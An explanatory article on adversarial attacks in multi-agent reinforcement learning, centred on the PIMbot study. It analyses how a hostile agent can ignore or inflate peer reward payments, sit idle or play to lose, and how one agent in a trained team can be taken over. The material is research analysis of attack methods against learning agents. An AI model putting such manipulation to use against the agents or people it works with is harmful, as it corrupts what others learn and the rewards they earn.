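# Adversarial attacks on cooperating and competing multi-agent reinforcement learners

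## What are multi-agent learners, social dilemmas and attacks on them?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use it for teams of robots, traffic signals, self-driving cars and video games. Each agent adjusts to what the others do, so a single hostile participant can distort what the whole group learns. An outsider can do the same by tampering with the agents' observations or rewards. An adversarial attack is a deliberate intervention of either kind. The attacker is whoever carries it out, and a victim is an agent whose behaviour or reward the attacker tries to change.

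*PIMbot* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack by one hostile robot inside a simulated team. The robot can choose its actions to steer the others, and it can manipulate the payments that agents in this setup make to one another. The attack extends a 2023 version, and the paper tests it in three small games: Escape Room, the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt.

### How a single agent learns

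At each time step $t$ an agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment, chooses an action $a_t$ and receives a number, the reward $r_t$. A robot in a corridor might observe its position, step left or right, and receive 10 at the exit and −1 for every other step. The agent chooses actions using its policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network with adjustable numbers $\theta$.

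The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of the rewards it collects in an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: at $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward one hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value. Write $J(\theta)$ for the return that the agent can expect under its current policy. Policy-gradient methods improve it by moving $\theta$ a small step in the direction

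$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad G_t=\sum_{l\ge t}\gamma^{\,l-t}\,r_l .$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters $\theta$ to make the action just taken more probable. $G_t$ is the discounted reward the agent collected from that step onwards. Its size sets how far the parameters move, and a negative value reverses the direction. Over many episodes, actions followed by high returns become more probable and the others become less probable.

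The agent needs only its rewards for this, not a model of its environment. The formula has no check on where a reward came from, so anyone who can alter $G_t$ can alter what the agent learns.

### Several agents at once

An environment with more than one learner is a Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and all agents' simultaneous actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. Each agent often sees only part of the state. The reward from the environment is called the extrinsic reward, to distinguish it from an incentive, which one agent gives another to change what the other learns.

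To each agent, the other agents are part of the environment. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making*, a conference tutorial by Radanović, Singla and colleagues (2022), uses the term "effective environment" for the game together with the other player's policy. When the other player changes its policy, the agent faces a different environment even though the rules of the game are the same. An attacker inside the group can therefore affect the other agents just by changing its own policy.

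The agents' reward functions determine whether a game is cooperative, competitive or mixed-motive. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In a purely competitive, or zero-sum, game between two agents, one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss. Mixed-motive games lie in between, and the agents' interests partly overlap. One formalism covers all three because the reward functions can be arbitrary, as *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) points out.

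### Social dilemmas

Social dilemmas are mixed-motive games in which each agent has a reason to act selfishly although all would do better if all cooperated. The simplest version is a matrix game, a single payoff table in which two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Four payoffs describe it: the reward $R$ that each receives if both cooperate, the punishment $P$ that each receives if both defect, the sucker payoff $S$ for cooperating with a defector, and the temptation payoff $T$ for defecting against a cooperator. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a matrix game as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

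- $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- $2R > T + S$: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- $T > R$, or $P > S$, or both.

The last condition gives players a motive to defect. If $T > R$, a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, a motive usually called greed. If $P > S$, a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too, a motive called fear. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, Stag Hunt has only fear, and Chicken has only greed.

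Outside a payoff table, though, a single action rarely amounts to cooperation. A robot helps its team through a long run of movements, and it can help more or less. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the labels to policies. They measure some trait of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and use two thresholds to pick out a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting ones (policies in between belong to neither). They take a policy from each set, let the four possible pairings play the Markov game from a given starting state, and enter the long-run payoffs in a table as $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$. The game is a sequential social dilemma if this table satisfies the four conditions for some starting states. A Markov game with a single state is an ordinary matrix game.

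They tested this on two games they designed. In Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove the rival for a while, but hitting gives no reward. After 40 million training steps, the agents had become aggressive where apples regrew slowly or removed rivals stayed out for a long time, and fairly peaceful where apples were plentiful. The researchers then matched policies from the peaceful settings, as cooperators, against policies from the aggressive ones, as defectors. Most of the resulting payoff tables that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and get a larger reward if both are close at the capture. This game produced all three classic types of dilemma, depending on the settings.

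Both games contain a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they differ as learning problems. Giving the agents larger neural networks made them defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues argue that this is because defecting is harder to learn in Gathering, where an agent must aim at a moving rival, while cooperating is harder to learn in Wolfpack, where the wolves must coordinate their hunt. This is a reason to be cautious about predicting an attack's effect on a group of learners from a payoff table alone.

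### The three games

In the **Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma**, two agents play the same matrix game repeatedly, and each sees what both did in the previous round. If both cooperate, each receives −1. If both defect, each receives −2. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator receives −3.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) took these payoffs from earlier work by Foerster and colleagues. It used them to test a new learning method in which agents can give each other rewards, which PIMbot exploits. The paper also analyses policy-gradient learning in a simplified version of the game without memory. Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever the partner does (0 instead of −1, or −2 instead of −3), so each update lowers an agent's probability of cooperating by $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Two plain learners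 therefore end up both defecting. A reward of more than 1 for cooperating, with none for defecting, would make each update raise the probability of cooperating instead.

**Escape Room.** Yang and colleagues introduced this game, written ER($N$,$M$), in which $M$ of $N$ agents must pull a lever so that another can leave through a door. Each agent is at the start, the lever or the door. Its reward is 0 for staying put, −1 for pulling the lever, and −1 for changing position while fewer than $M$ agents are at the lever. An agent at the door while at least $M$ agents pull the lever receives 10, and the episode ends. Otherwise, it ends after five steps. The highest total reward in ER(2,1) is 9, with one agent receiving −1 and the other 10, and in ER(3,2) it is 8. Ordinary policy-gradient agents do not reach these totals. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, they either stayed at the start or rushed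 to the door, and their total reward was negative.

Li and colleagues ran their attack on ER(2,1), ER(4,2) and ER(4,3). Only ER(4,2) has a spare agent, which considerably affects how much damage an attacker can do.

**Stag Hunt.** Each of $N$ agents hunts either a stag or a hare. In Li and colleagues' version, with two, three or four agents, a stag gives a reward of 5 only if all $N$ hunt it together, and a hare gives 1 whatever the others do. If a failed stag hunt gives no reward, then with two agents the stag is the better choice when the partner hunts it more than one time in five. Below that rate the hare is better, so a learner that keeps meeting an unreliable partner will gradually switch to hunting hares.

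Li and colleagues treat all three games as social dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues' conditions give a less uniform picture:

| Game (two agents, one step) | $R$ | $P$ | $S$ | $T$ | Motive to defect | All four conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 | Greed and fear | Yes |
| Stag Hunt (failed stag hunt pays 0) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fear | Yes |
| Escape Room, ER(2,1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 10 | Greed | No |

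In the table, pulling the lever in Escape Room counts as cooperating and going to the door counts as defecting. If both agents pull the lever, nobody is at the door and each agent loses 1, which is no better than if both had gone to the door. The first three conditions fail. Escape Room needs a division of labour, and the conflict is over which agent has to pull the lever. It is a social dilemma only in the looser sense that selfish learners do badly and one agent has to take a loss for another to gain. This difference may help explain cases where the same attack produces different results in the three games.

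### What an attacker can do, when, and with what knowledge

Radanović and colleagues separate attackers who control one of the agents from attackers who manipulate the interaction between the agents and their environment.

An attacker who controls an agent can make it idle, obstruct the others, or act in ways that teach them bad behavior. If agents can give one another incentives, the attacker also decides which ones to send and whether to respond to those the agent receives. If the agents communicate, the attacker can send false messages. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to generate the most damaging messages for teams that coordinate by communicating, and Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, developed ways of choosing which agent to mislead and which message to alter.

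An attacker outside the group can interfere with the interaction between a learner and its environment. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists four things that such an attacker may change: the state of the environment, the victim's observation of it, the victim's action and the victim's reward. The paper considers a single victim and shows that finding the best attack is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, with the victim as part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker can solve it with standard methods.

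In Liu and Lai's model, the attacker can tamper with the action an agent chooses by replacing it before it reaches the environment. The environment responds to the replacement, but the agent, which does not know that an attacker exists, credits the result to the action it chose and learns something false about that action. The attacker can also change the reward before it reaches the agent.

A policy is vulnerable in different ways during and after training. During training, false rewards or a disruptive partner shape the policy itself, and the effect can persist after the attacker has left. After training, false rewards usually achieve nothing because the agent no longer updates on them, so the attacker has to find situations that the policy handles badly. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, survey only these later attacks, which they call execution-time attacks. One type is the adversarial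 policy, an opponent that the attacker trains against a frozen victim solely to make it lose. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden weakness during training and triggers it afterwards. PIMbot is a training-time attack in which the attacker keeps learning alongside the other agents.

Liu and Lai distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole Markov game, including its transition probabilities and reward functions. A gray-box attacker knows neither the game nor the agents' learning algorithms, but knows the target policy, which is the behaviour it wants the agents to end up with. A black-box attacker doesn't know the target policy either. It has only its own reward function, which scores outcomes by how much it wants them, and must learn from experience what behaviour produces the outcomes it prefers. To hurt agent $i$, for instance, it can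 use $1 - R_i$, where $R_i$ is that agent's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. To benefit a group of agents, it can use the sum of their rewards.

The PIMbot attacker does not fit neatly into this scheme. Like a black-box attacker with modest powers, it has no model of the game. But the version that pursues two objectives at once needs to see the other agents' rewards, because it estimates their returns and the team's total from the episodes it plays. A robot in a real team might not have that information.

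### How to measure the damage

Three measures recur in the experiments. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agents complete the task. The per-agent reward is each agent's own return, which shows who gains and who loses. Team welfare is the sum of all agents' returns.

These measures can easily disagree. If the attacker in ER(2,1) always takes the door and its partner always pulls the lever, the success rate is perfect and team welfare is 9, the best possible. Only the per-agent rewards, 10 and −1, show that one agent benefits at the other's expense.

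The success rate also means different things in different games. In Stag Hunt, Li and colleagues define it as the average team reward, mainly from stags, divided by 5, the reward for catching a stag. If hares count in that average, a group that never catches a stag still scores 0.2. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no task to complete, and they report a success rate for it without defining success. It probably measures mutual cooperation in some way, but this is a guess.

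In Li and colleagues' formula for team welfare, each agent's reward includes the incentives it receives, while the giver's loss appears in a separate term. A large incentive from the attacker therefore raises measured welfare even if no agent has moved closer to the door.

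## How can an attacker misuse the rewards that agents pay one another?

Ordinary policy-gradient learners defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and fail in Escape Room because cooperating lowers each agent's own reward. If another agent makes up the loss, cooperating becomes the better choice. Yang and colleagues used this idea in Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a method in which each agent learns whom to reward and for what. PIMbot attacks agents that learn with LIO by exploiting the method's assumptions that every agent learns from the rewards it receives from others and that these rewards have a sensible size.

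### How LIO agents learn to pay

A LIO agent has a policy that chooses its actions, as in any policy-gradient learner, and a separate neural network, the incentive function, that determines how much it rewards each of the other agents. At every step, all agents commit to their actions and disclose them. Each incentive function then sets its rewards based on what its agent observes and the actions the others have just chosen. A reward lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, so agents cannot penalize one another. Yang and colleagues set the maximum at 2 in Escape Room and 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, enough to outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating.

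Training repeats a cycle of four steps.

1. The agents play an episode. At each time step, agent $j$ receives its extrinsic reward plus whatever the others pay it:

$$r^j_t = r^{j,\text{env}}_t+\sum_{i\neq j} r^{\,i\to j}_t .$$

2. Each agent updates its policy by the usual policy gradient on this total, which gives new policy parameters $\hat\theta^j$. The update treats a payment from another agent exactly like a reward from the environment.

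3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.

4. Each agent $i$ adjusts the parameters $\eta^i$ of its incentive function to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat r^{\,i,\text{env}}_t\Big]-\kappa\,L(\eta^i).$$

The first term is the agent's own extrinsic return in the second episode. $L$ is the discounted total of the rewards it gave other agents in the first episode, and $\kappa$ is the weight on $L$.

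Payments affect the second episode only through what the recipients learned from them. The gradient of the first term is therefore a product of two factors, summed over recipients:

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}J^i .$$

The first factor measures how a slightly different payment would have changed agent $j$'s new policy. The second measures how much that change would help the payer. In ER(2,1), for example, a larger payment for pulling the lever makes the partner more likely to pull it, and the payer can then leave through the door for a reward of 10.

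A simpler design treats giving a reward as one more action. Yang and colleagues tried this, and their agents solved Escape Room in some runs and failed in others. The design is unreliable because giving a reward benefits the giver only after the recipient has learned from it, usually many episodes later, while a policy gradient credits an action only with what follows in the same episode.

To work out the first factor, the payer needs a model of how the recipient learns. In the basic version of LIO, each agent has direct access to the others' policy parameters. In a decentralised version, each agent estimates the others' policies from the actions it sees, but still needs to know their observations and rewards. Both versions assume that recipients learn from payments in the standard way.

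The penalty for giving rewards to other agents is used to train only the giver's incentive function, not its policy, and the environment does not deduct these rewards from the giver's extrinsic reward. Yang and colleagues found the results sensitive to the penalty's weight. If the weight is too high, the rewards given shrink to zero before any agent has had time to learn from them, and if it is zero, nothing discourages pointless rewards. They set the weight to zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments.

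### What happens when everyone follows the rules

LIO worked well on the small games. Over 20 runs of each, the agents' joint return came close to the maximum of 9 in ER(2,1) and 8 in ER(3,2). One or two agents learned to pull the lever, and another learned to leave and to reward them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the joint reward approached −2 per round, the value for mutual cooperation. The decentralised version also solved both Escape Rooms, but more slowly.

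For the simplified Prisoner's Dilemma without memory, Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation. Let $\eta_C$ and $\eta_D$ be what agent 1 pays agent 2 for cooperating and for defecting. At each update, agent 2's probability of cooperating changes by

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,(\eta_C-\eta_D-1),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Agent 1 gains exactly 2 when its partner cooperates, whatever it does itself: it receives −1 instead of −3 if it cooperates and 0 instead of −2 if it defects. Its updates therefore always raise $\eta_C$ and lower $\eta_D$. Once the difference exceeds 1, agent 2 starts moving towards cooperation. Agent 2 does the same to agent 1, and both end up cooperating.

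The proof assumes that both agents pay each other and respond to being paid. Yang and colleagues also paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner that cannot pay. The LIO agent gains 2 when its partner cooperates, so it learns to pay for that cooperation. But nobody pays the LIO agent to cooperate, so its own probability of cooperating keeps falling. It ends up defecting while its partner cooperates, and the joint reward settles near −3.

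That total is better than the −4 of mutual defection, but the payer takes the whole gain. Its extrinsic reward rises from −2 to 0 per round, while its partner's falls from −2 to −3. Whether the partner really loses depends on what the payments are worth. The payer has to offer more than 1 per round to teach the partner to cooperate, so if the payments have real value, the partner ends up slightly better off than under mutual defection. If a payment is just a number in the partner's learning algorithm, the partner is worse off by 1 per round. In a report that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, one referee asked what the currency of reward might be in the real world.

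A second experiment suggests that an agent giving rewards may not have to offset the recipient's losses for long. In this version of Escape Room, only one agent can use the door and only the other can pull the lever. The lever-puller loses 1 by pulling and would get 0 by staying put. A LIO agent at the door soon taught an ordinary learner to pull the lever, and their combined return approached 9. But the lever-puller's average reward, including the LIO agent's incentives, stayed below 0. Yang and colleagues explain that the incentives had to exceed 1 only early in training. By the time they fell, the lever-puller had a strong habit of pulling and was exploring too little to discover that staying put had become better. The LIO agent was maximising its own reward, as LIO agents do, and was not designed as an attacker. Yang and colleagues describe preventing such misuse of incentives as an open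 problem.

### An attacker that ignores the payments it receives

PIMbot's first manipulation of the payments, "partial communication", takes one small change to a LIO agent. The attacker leaves incoming payments out of the reward it learns from, so its policy maximises extrinsic reward alone:

$$r^{SC}_t = r^{\text{env}}_t .$$

(*SC* stands for self-centred.) It keeps paying the others and adjusting those payments as in step 4, so it can still influence them even though their payments can no longer influence it.

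Yang and colleagues' formulas give the result for the simplified Prisoner's Dilemma. An attacker that ignores payments has the same policy update as a LIO agent that receives none, so its probability of cooperating falls by $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ with each update. Its partner still responds to payments and learns to cooperate once the attacker pays enough. The outcome is the same as with the ordinary learner, except that the partner can now also waste payments on the attacker. Li and colleagues report a similar result from experiments with the full game, in which the attacker reached the highest reward available to a single agent. They note that such an attacker cannot help the pair reach its joint optimum.

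In Escape Room, the team converged faster with the attacker present than with LIO alone. Convergence fell from 20,000 episodes to 12,500 in ER(2,1), a reduction of 37.5 per cent, and from 14,000 to 10,500 in ER(4,2), a reduction of 25 per cent. The attacker also earned more than any other agent.

The attack does less harm than it may seem to, because one agent has to pull the lever in ER(2,1) even when both LIO agents are honest. Before payments, that agent earns −1 and the other earns 10. Honest agents start out alike, so either can become the winner. If the chances are even, each can expect an extrinsic return of 4.5 before training starts. Against an attacker that always takes the door, an honest agent can expect −1. The attack doesn't change the success rate or the combined return, but it removes the other agent's chance of winning.

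Li and colleagues argue that honest LIO agents can fall into "reciprocity traps", in which they keep adjusting to one another's changing payments and make little progress on the task. In their view, the team learned faster because an agent that ignores payments gives the others a stable partner to adapt to. They report the faster learning across ten random seeds in configurations where the team has an agent to spare.

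This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The attacker's policy keeps learning from extrinsic reward and its payments keep changing, so it is not a fixed partner. Only its lack of response to what others pay stays fixed. Redundancy also doesn't explain the results well, since ER(2,1) has no spare agent by the paper's own classification, yet it showed the larger speed-up. The paper also did not isolate the supposed cause, which would require measuring how much the other agents' gradients fluctuate with and without the attacker, or replacing the attacker with an agent whose policy is frozen.

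A simpler explanation is that the attacker determines who does what. Escape Room is hard because someone has to take the lever, and at first every LIO agent tries to pay the others to do it. The others cannot pay the attacker to go to the lever, so it heads for the door. In ER(2,1), this leaves its partner only one useful role. In ER(4,2), it determines only one of four roles, which would explain the smaller speed-up. Yang and colleagues' experiment with fixed roles also supports this explanation, because the pair learned quickly even though the payer's behaviour kept changing. Two convergence times are not enough to decide between the explanations. One test would be to assign the door to an honest LIO agent that still learns from payments. If the team speeds up just as much, the cause is the division of roles and not the attacker's indifference to payments.

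In partial communication, unlike most attacks, the attacker tampers only with its own agent's learning. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) analyzes in general, theoretical terms the reasons that users of learning algorithms have to do this. The paper notes that, depending on the game, an outcome useful to one player may reduce another's utility. PIMbot's results fit this, since the same change to the attacker's reward left the team's total near its best in Escape Room but below its best in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

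### An attacker that pays everyone too much

In the second and much cruder manipulation, the "fake incentive", the attacker pays every other agent the same large amount, $C$, whatever they do. In Escape Room, Li and colleagues set $C$ to 50, five times the largest reward in the game and 25 times the maximum payment in LIO. That maximum does not stop the attacker because it is part of the sender's own incentive function, which the attacker can replace. LIO recipients cannot refuse a payment and do not check its size.

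The agents had some success during the first 1,800 episodes or so, while they were still exploring. After that, their success rate fell almost to zero.

Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of the constant, which is so much larger than the other rewards that a victim's total reward is about 50 whatever it does. Its expected return therefore hardly depends on its policy, so the gradient is close to zero and the policy stops changing. In the 2023 version of the paper, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that victims neither change their policies nor explore.

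The policy gradient depends on the absolute difference between rewards, but the argument relies on the relative difference. If one action earns a reward of 10 and another earns −1, adding 50 to both gives 60 and 49. The relative difference shrinks, but the rewards are still 11 apart.

#### When every episode has the same length

Suppose that every episode lasts exactly $H$ steps, numbered from 0, and that the attacker pays $C$ at each one. The victim's return from step $t$ onwards increases by

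$$b_t=C\sum_{l=t}^{H-1}\gamma^{\,l-t}=C\,\frac{1-\gamma^{H-t}}{1-\gamma},$$

which depends on how many steps remain but not on the victim's action. Its contribution to the expected gradient at a state $s_t$ is

$$b_t\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)
= b_t\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=b_t\,\nabla_\theta 1=0 .$$

The probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so they cannot all increase together. A bonus that rewards every action equally therefore leaves the expected gradient exactly as it was before the attack, for any value of $C$.

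The constant bonus does make learning much noisier. An agent estimates its gradient from the episodes it plays, and in each one the bonus pushes the estimate toward whatever action the agent took, in proportion to the bonus's size. These pushes cancel out only over many episodes.

Suppose the simplified Prisoner's Dilemma lasts five rounds with $\gamma=0.99$, two agents each cooperate half the time, and the policy has a single adjustable number, the log-odds of cooperating. Without the bonus, the random variation in a gradient estimated from one episode is about 5 times as large as the gradient itself, and averaging over about 22 episodes makes the two equal. With a bonus of 50 per round, the variation is about 140 times as large as the gradient, and making them equal takes about 20,000 episodes.

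Noise this large could also stop an agent from learning in another way. Since every return is now large and positive, each update makes the action the agent just took more probable, whether it was good or bad. A few chance repetitions can then fix the agent on one action. Once it takes that action nearly every time, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ for the action is close to zero and the policy barely changes. Li and colleagues may therefore be right that victims stop learning, but the cause would be updates that are too large, rather than a lack of updates. The agent would still explore somewhat, because Yang and colleagues' settings for ER(2,1) reduce the share of random moves from 50 to 10 per cent over the first 1,000 episodes and then keep it there.

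How badly this affects a learner depends on its algorithm. The policy gradient that LIO uses in Escape Room and the Prisoner's Dilemma scales the update for each action by the full return. Many other algorithms first subtract an estimate of the average return, which would remove most of a constant bonus once the estimate had adjusted to it. Yang and colleagues used a learner of this type for their larger game, Cleanup.

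#### When success ends the episode

In Escape Room, an agent that leaves through the door ends the episode early. Li and colleagues' formula adds a constant to the victim's reward at every time step, so leaving early stops the added reward.

If PIMbot keeps Yang and colleagues' limit of five steps, the discounted returns of a victim in ER(2,1) are as follows:

| What happens | Victim's return, no attack | Victim's return with 50 per step |
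|---|---|---|
| Victim leaves by the door at the first step | 10 | 60 |
| Victim pulls the lever and the attacker leaves at the first step | −1 | 49 |
| Victim stays at the start for all five steps | 0 | 245 |

The last figure is $50\times(1+0.99+0.99^2+0.99^3+0.99^4)\approx 245$. Finishing at once leaves the victim 185 worse off if it is the one to leave and 196 worse off if it pulls the lever. The expected gradient therefore changes, and it pushes the victim strongly away from completing the task.

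A much smaller payment would be enough. By leaving at the first step, a victim gains 10 and gives up four later payments, worth $3.9\,C$ after discounting, so stalling is better whenever $C$ exceeds about 2.6. LIO's maximum of 2 is just below this, so a single payer that respects the limit cannot make an agent stay when the door is open. It can still discourage an agent from pulling the lever by paying it at every step regardless of what it does, because that agent loses 1 by pulling even without the attack. The victim would earn the most by collecting payments for four steps and leaving at the fifth, but the agents observe positions and have no clock to tell them when the fifth step comes.

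Noise and stalling would both reduce the success rate, but in different patterns. If noise froze the victim at one of its three positions at random, the victim would stay at the lever in about a third of runs. In those runs the attacker could learn to use the door, because it receives no fake payments and still learns normally, so the average success rate would stay well above zero. If the victim learns to stall, nearly every run should fail and episodes should run to the five-step limit. The near-zero success rate that Li and colleagues report fits stalling better, but this is an inference from the formulas. They did not run an experiment that separates the two effects.

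Li and colleagues' results for the fake incentive come from Escape Room, where the constant reward also encourages agents not to finish. An easy experiment could separate this effect from noise. The attacker could give the whole reward once, at the start of the episode, so that the victim would lose nothing by finishing early. Any remaining damage would come from noise. The attack could also be tested in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, which always lasts five rounds in Yang and colleagues' set-up. There, the constant reward should make learning slow and erratic without favouring defection on average.

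### Peer rewards beyond LIO

Misdirected rewards between agents can change behaviour even when nobody intends harm. In Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only if someone clears waste from a river. Yang and colleagues' LIO agents divided the work, with one cleaning and the other harvesting and rewarding the cleaner. In one experiment, a reliable cleaner stopped cleaning for a while around episode 30,000, which they attribute to rewards for the wrong actions. After 40,000 episodes, the harvester's incentive function also rewarded its partner for firing the cleaning beam and missing. They attribute this to the partner almost never missing by then, which left the function unable to distinguish misses from hits. The damage was small, but it shows that agents respond to rewards from others even when those rewards are for the wrong actions.

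Research on other ways of exchanging rewards has mostly looked at how they help agents cooperate. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) is a first study of learning agents that deliberately pass rewards to one another. Gifts greatly improved learning in a game about taking shared resources, though Lupu and Precup describe the effects of gifts on learning as complex. Yang and colleagues cite this work as an example of giving under a budget. Under such a budget, an attacker with less than 50 to give could not send even one of PIMbot's fake payments.

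A scheme called MATE is closer to PIMbot's concerns. Agents exchange tokens that act as rewards, in two phases, so a recipient can respond to the sender. *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) tests MATE on three social dilemmas and reports considerably more cooperation than with earlier peer-reward methods. It also evaluates MATE with agents that deviate from the protocol and with communication failures. An agent that accepts tokens but does not respond as expected resembles PIMbot's partial communicator. However, a deviating agent need not be an optimised attacker, and MATE's tokens work differently from LIO's learned payments, so success in these tests would not guarantee resistance to PIMbot.

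The size of the payments also matters among honest agents. Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) found in *MEDIATE* that MATE's token values need careful selection. They had the agents agree on a value through a decentralised consensus procedure, which outperformed fixed tokens. Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, argue that fixed, hand-tuned values adapt poorly when the environment changes, and propose tokens that adjust during learning. Both changes aim to improve cooperation, and neither addresses what happens if a participant manipulates the process that sets the value. An attacker that could raise an agreed token value would affect every payment in the group, whereas PIMbot's attacker controls only its own payments.

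## How much harm can one team member do through its own actions?

PIMbot's attacker can also do damage by playing badly, without tampering with payments. Li and colleagues tested a "bypass policy", in which the attacker stays where it starts and does nothing, and a "reverse policy", in which it learns to minimize its own reward.

### Doing nothing and playing to lose

An idle attacker cut the success rate to zero in ER(2,1) and ER(4,3), which need every agent. ER(4,2) needs only two agents at the lever and one at the door, so the three honest agents finished without the attacker. Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues first reported these results in 2023. The 2026 version repeats them and adds a demonstration that showed the same pattern in simulated robots, with random layouts and starting positions and a little noise in sensing and movement.

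The honest agents eventually give up in the games that fail. In ER(2,1), for example, the honest agent cannot leave while nobody pulls the lever, and it gains nothing by pulling the lever itself, so its best option is to stay at the start for a reward of 0. Rewarding the attacker for moving doesn't help, because an idle attacker does not learn.

Li and colleagues write that the team in ER(4,2) still reaches the best possible total reward, but this may overstate how well it does. Yang and colleagues' reward rule seems to let two agents leave through the door together. If so, four honest agents could earn 18 in total (two rewards of 10, minus 2 for the lever), while three honest agents and an idle one could earn only 8, even though the success rate would be perfect in both cases.

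The reverse policy changes one sign in the learning rule, so the attacker learns to lower its total reward, including rewards from other agents. Measured by success rate, this did no more damage than doing nothing. The rate again fell to zero in ER(2,1) and ER(4,3), and the team again succeeded in ER(4,2).

### Why losing on purpose can help the team

Li and colleagues describe the reversed attacker at one point as minimising the collective reward, but their formula contains only the attacker's own reward. The difference matters in Escape Room. These are the attacker's rewards for a single step of ER(2,1), with both agents at the start and no payments:

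| Partner's choice | Attacker stays | Attacker pulls the lever | Attacker goes to the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Pulls the lever | 0 | −1 | 10 |
| Goes to the door | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Pulling the lever gives the attacker the lowest reward available to it, whatever the partner does. But if the partner is at the door, pulling the lever lets it leave with 10, and the pair earns 9, the best possible total. An attacker that only wanted to lose points of its own in this one-step game could therefore help its partner and do less harm than an idle teammate.

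Payments change this. A LIO agent learns to pay its partner for pulling the lever, and a payment of 2 turns the −1 in the middle column into +1. If the partner is at the door, the attacker now gets its lowest reward by going there too, so nobody pulls the lever. Any payment above zero is enough to break the tie.

The honest agent also has trouble correcting its mistake, because LIO estimates how a payment will affect the recipient's learning by assuming an ordinary learner. For a reversed attacker, this estimate has the wrong sign, so when the honest agent raises the payment to attract the attacker to the lever, it drives the attacker further away. Li and colleagues report that the attacker reduces the incentives it receives, which is consistent with it learning to avoid whatever earns them.

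The attacker has another reason not to help, because it can lose more in a longer episode. By changing position at every step, it can lose 1 each time, or about 4.9 over five steps after discounting. Pulling the lever for a partner at the door ends the episode at a loss of only 1. A reversed attacker that learns to look ahead may therefore keep the game going even without payments. Li and colleagues do not report running the reverse policy with payments switched off, which would show how much each reason contributes.

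The same attacker would behave differently in the other two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without payments, it would always cooperate, because cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 whatever its partner does. In a two-agent Stag Hunt, it would hunt hares whenever its partner hunted the stag, which does hurt the partner.

To harm a team reliably, an attacker has to try to lower the team's reward and not just its own. In a fully cooperative game the two rewards are the same, so the reverse policy is a serious attack. Most research on hostile team members uses cooperative games.

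### Taking over one agent in a trained team

In 2022, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker that takes over one member of a trained cooperative team. The other agents' policies are frozen, and the attacker can change only what its own agent does. They compared four strategies:

- **Randomly timed:** the attacker makes its agent act at random in a chosen share of time steps.
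- **Strategically timed:** it intervenes only when the agent's original policy strongly prefers one action, on the theory that these moments matter most.
- **Counterfactual:** it learns actions that make the teammates behave as differently as possible from how they would have behaved otherwise.
- **Zero-sum:** it learns to minimise the team's reward.

In the white-box version, the attacker knows the policies and rewards of all agents. In the black-box version, it first watches the team play, infers a reward function, and trains neural networks to imitate the other agents.

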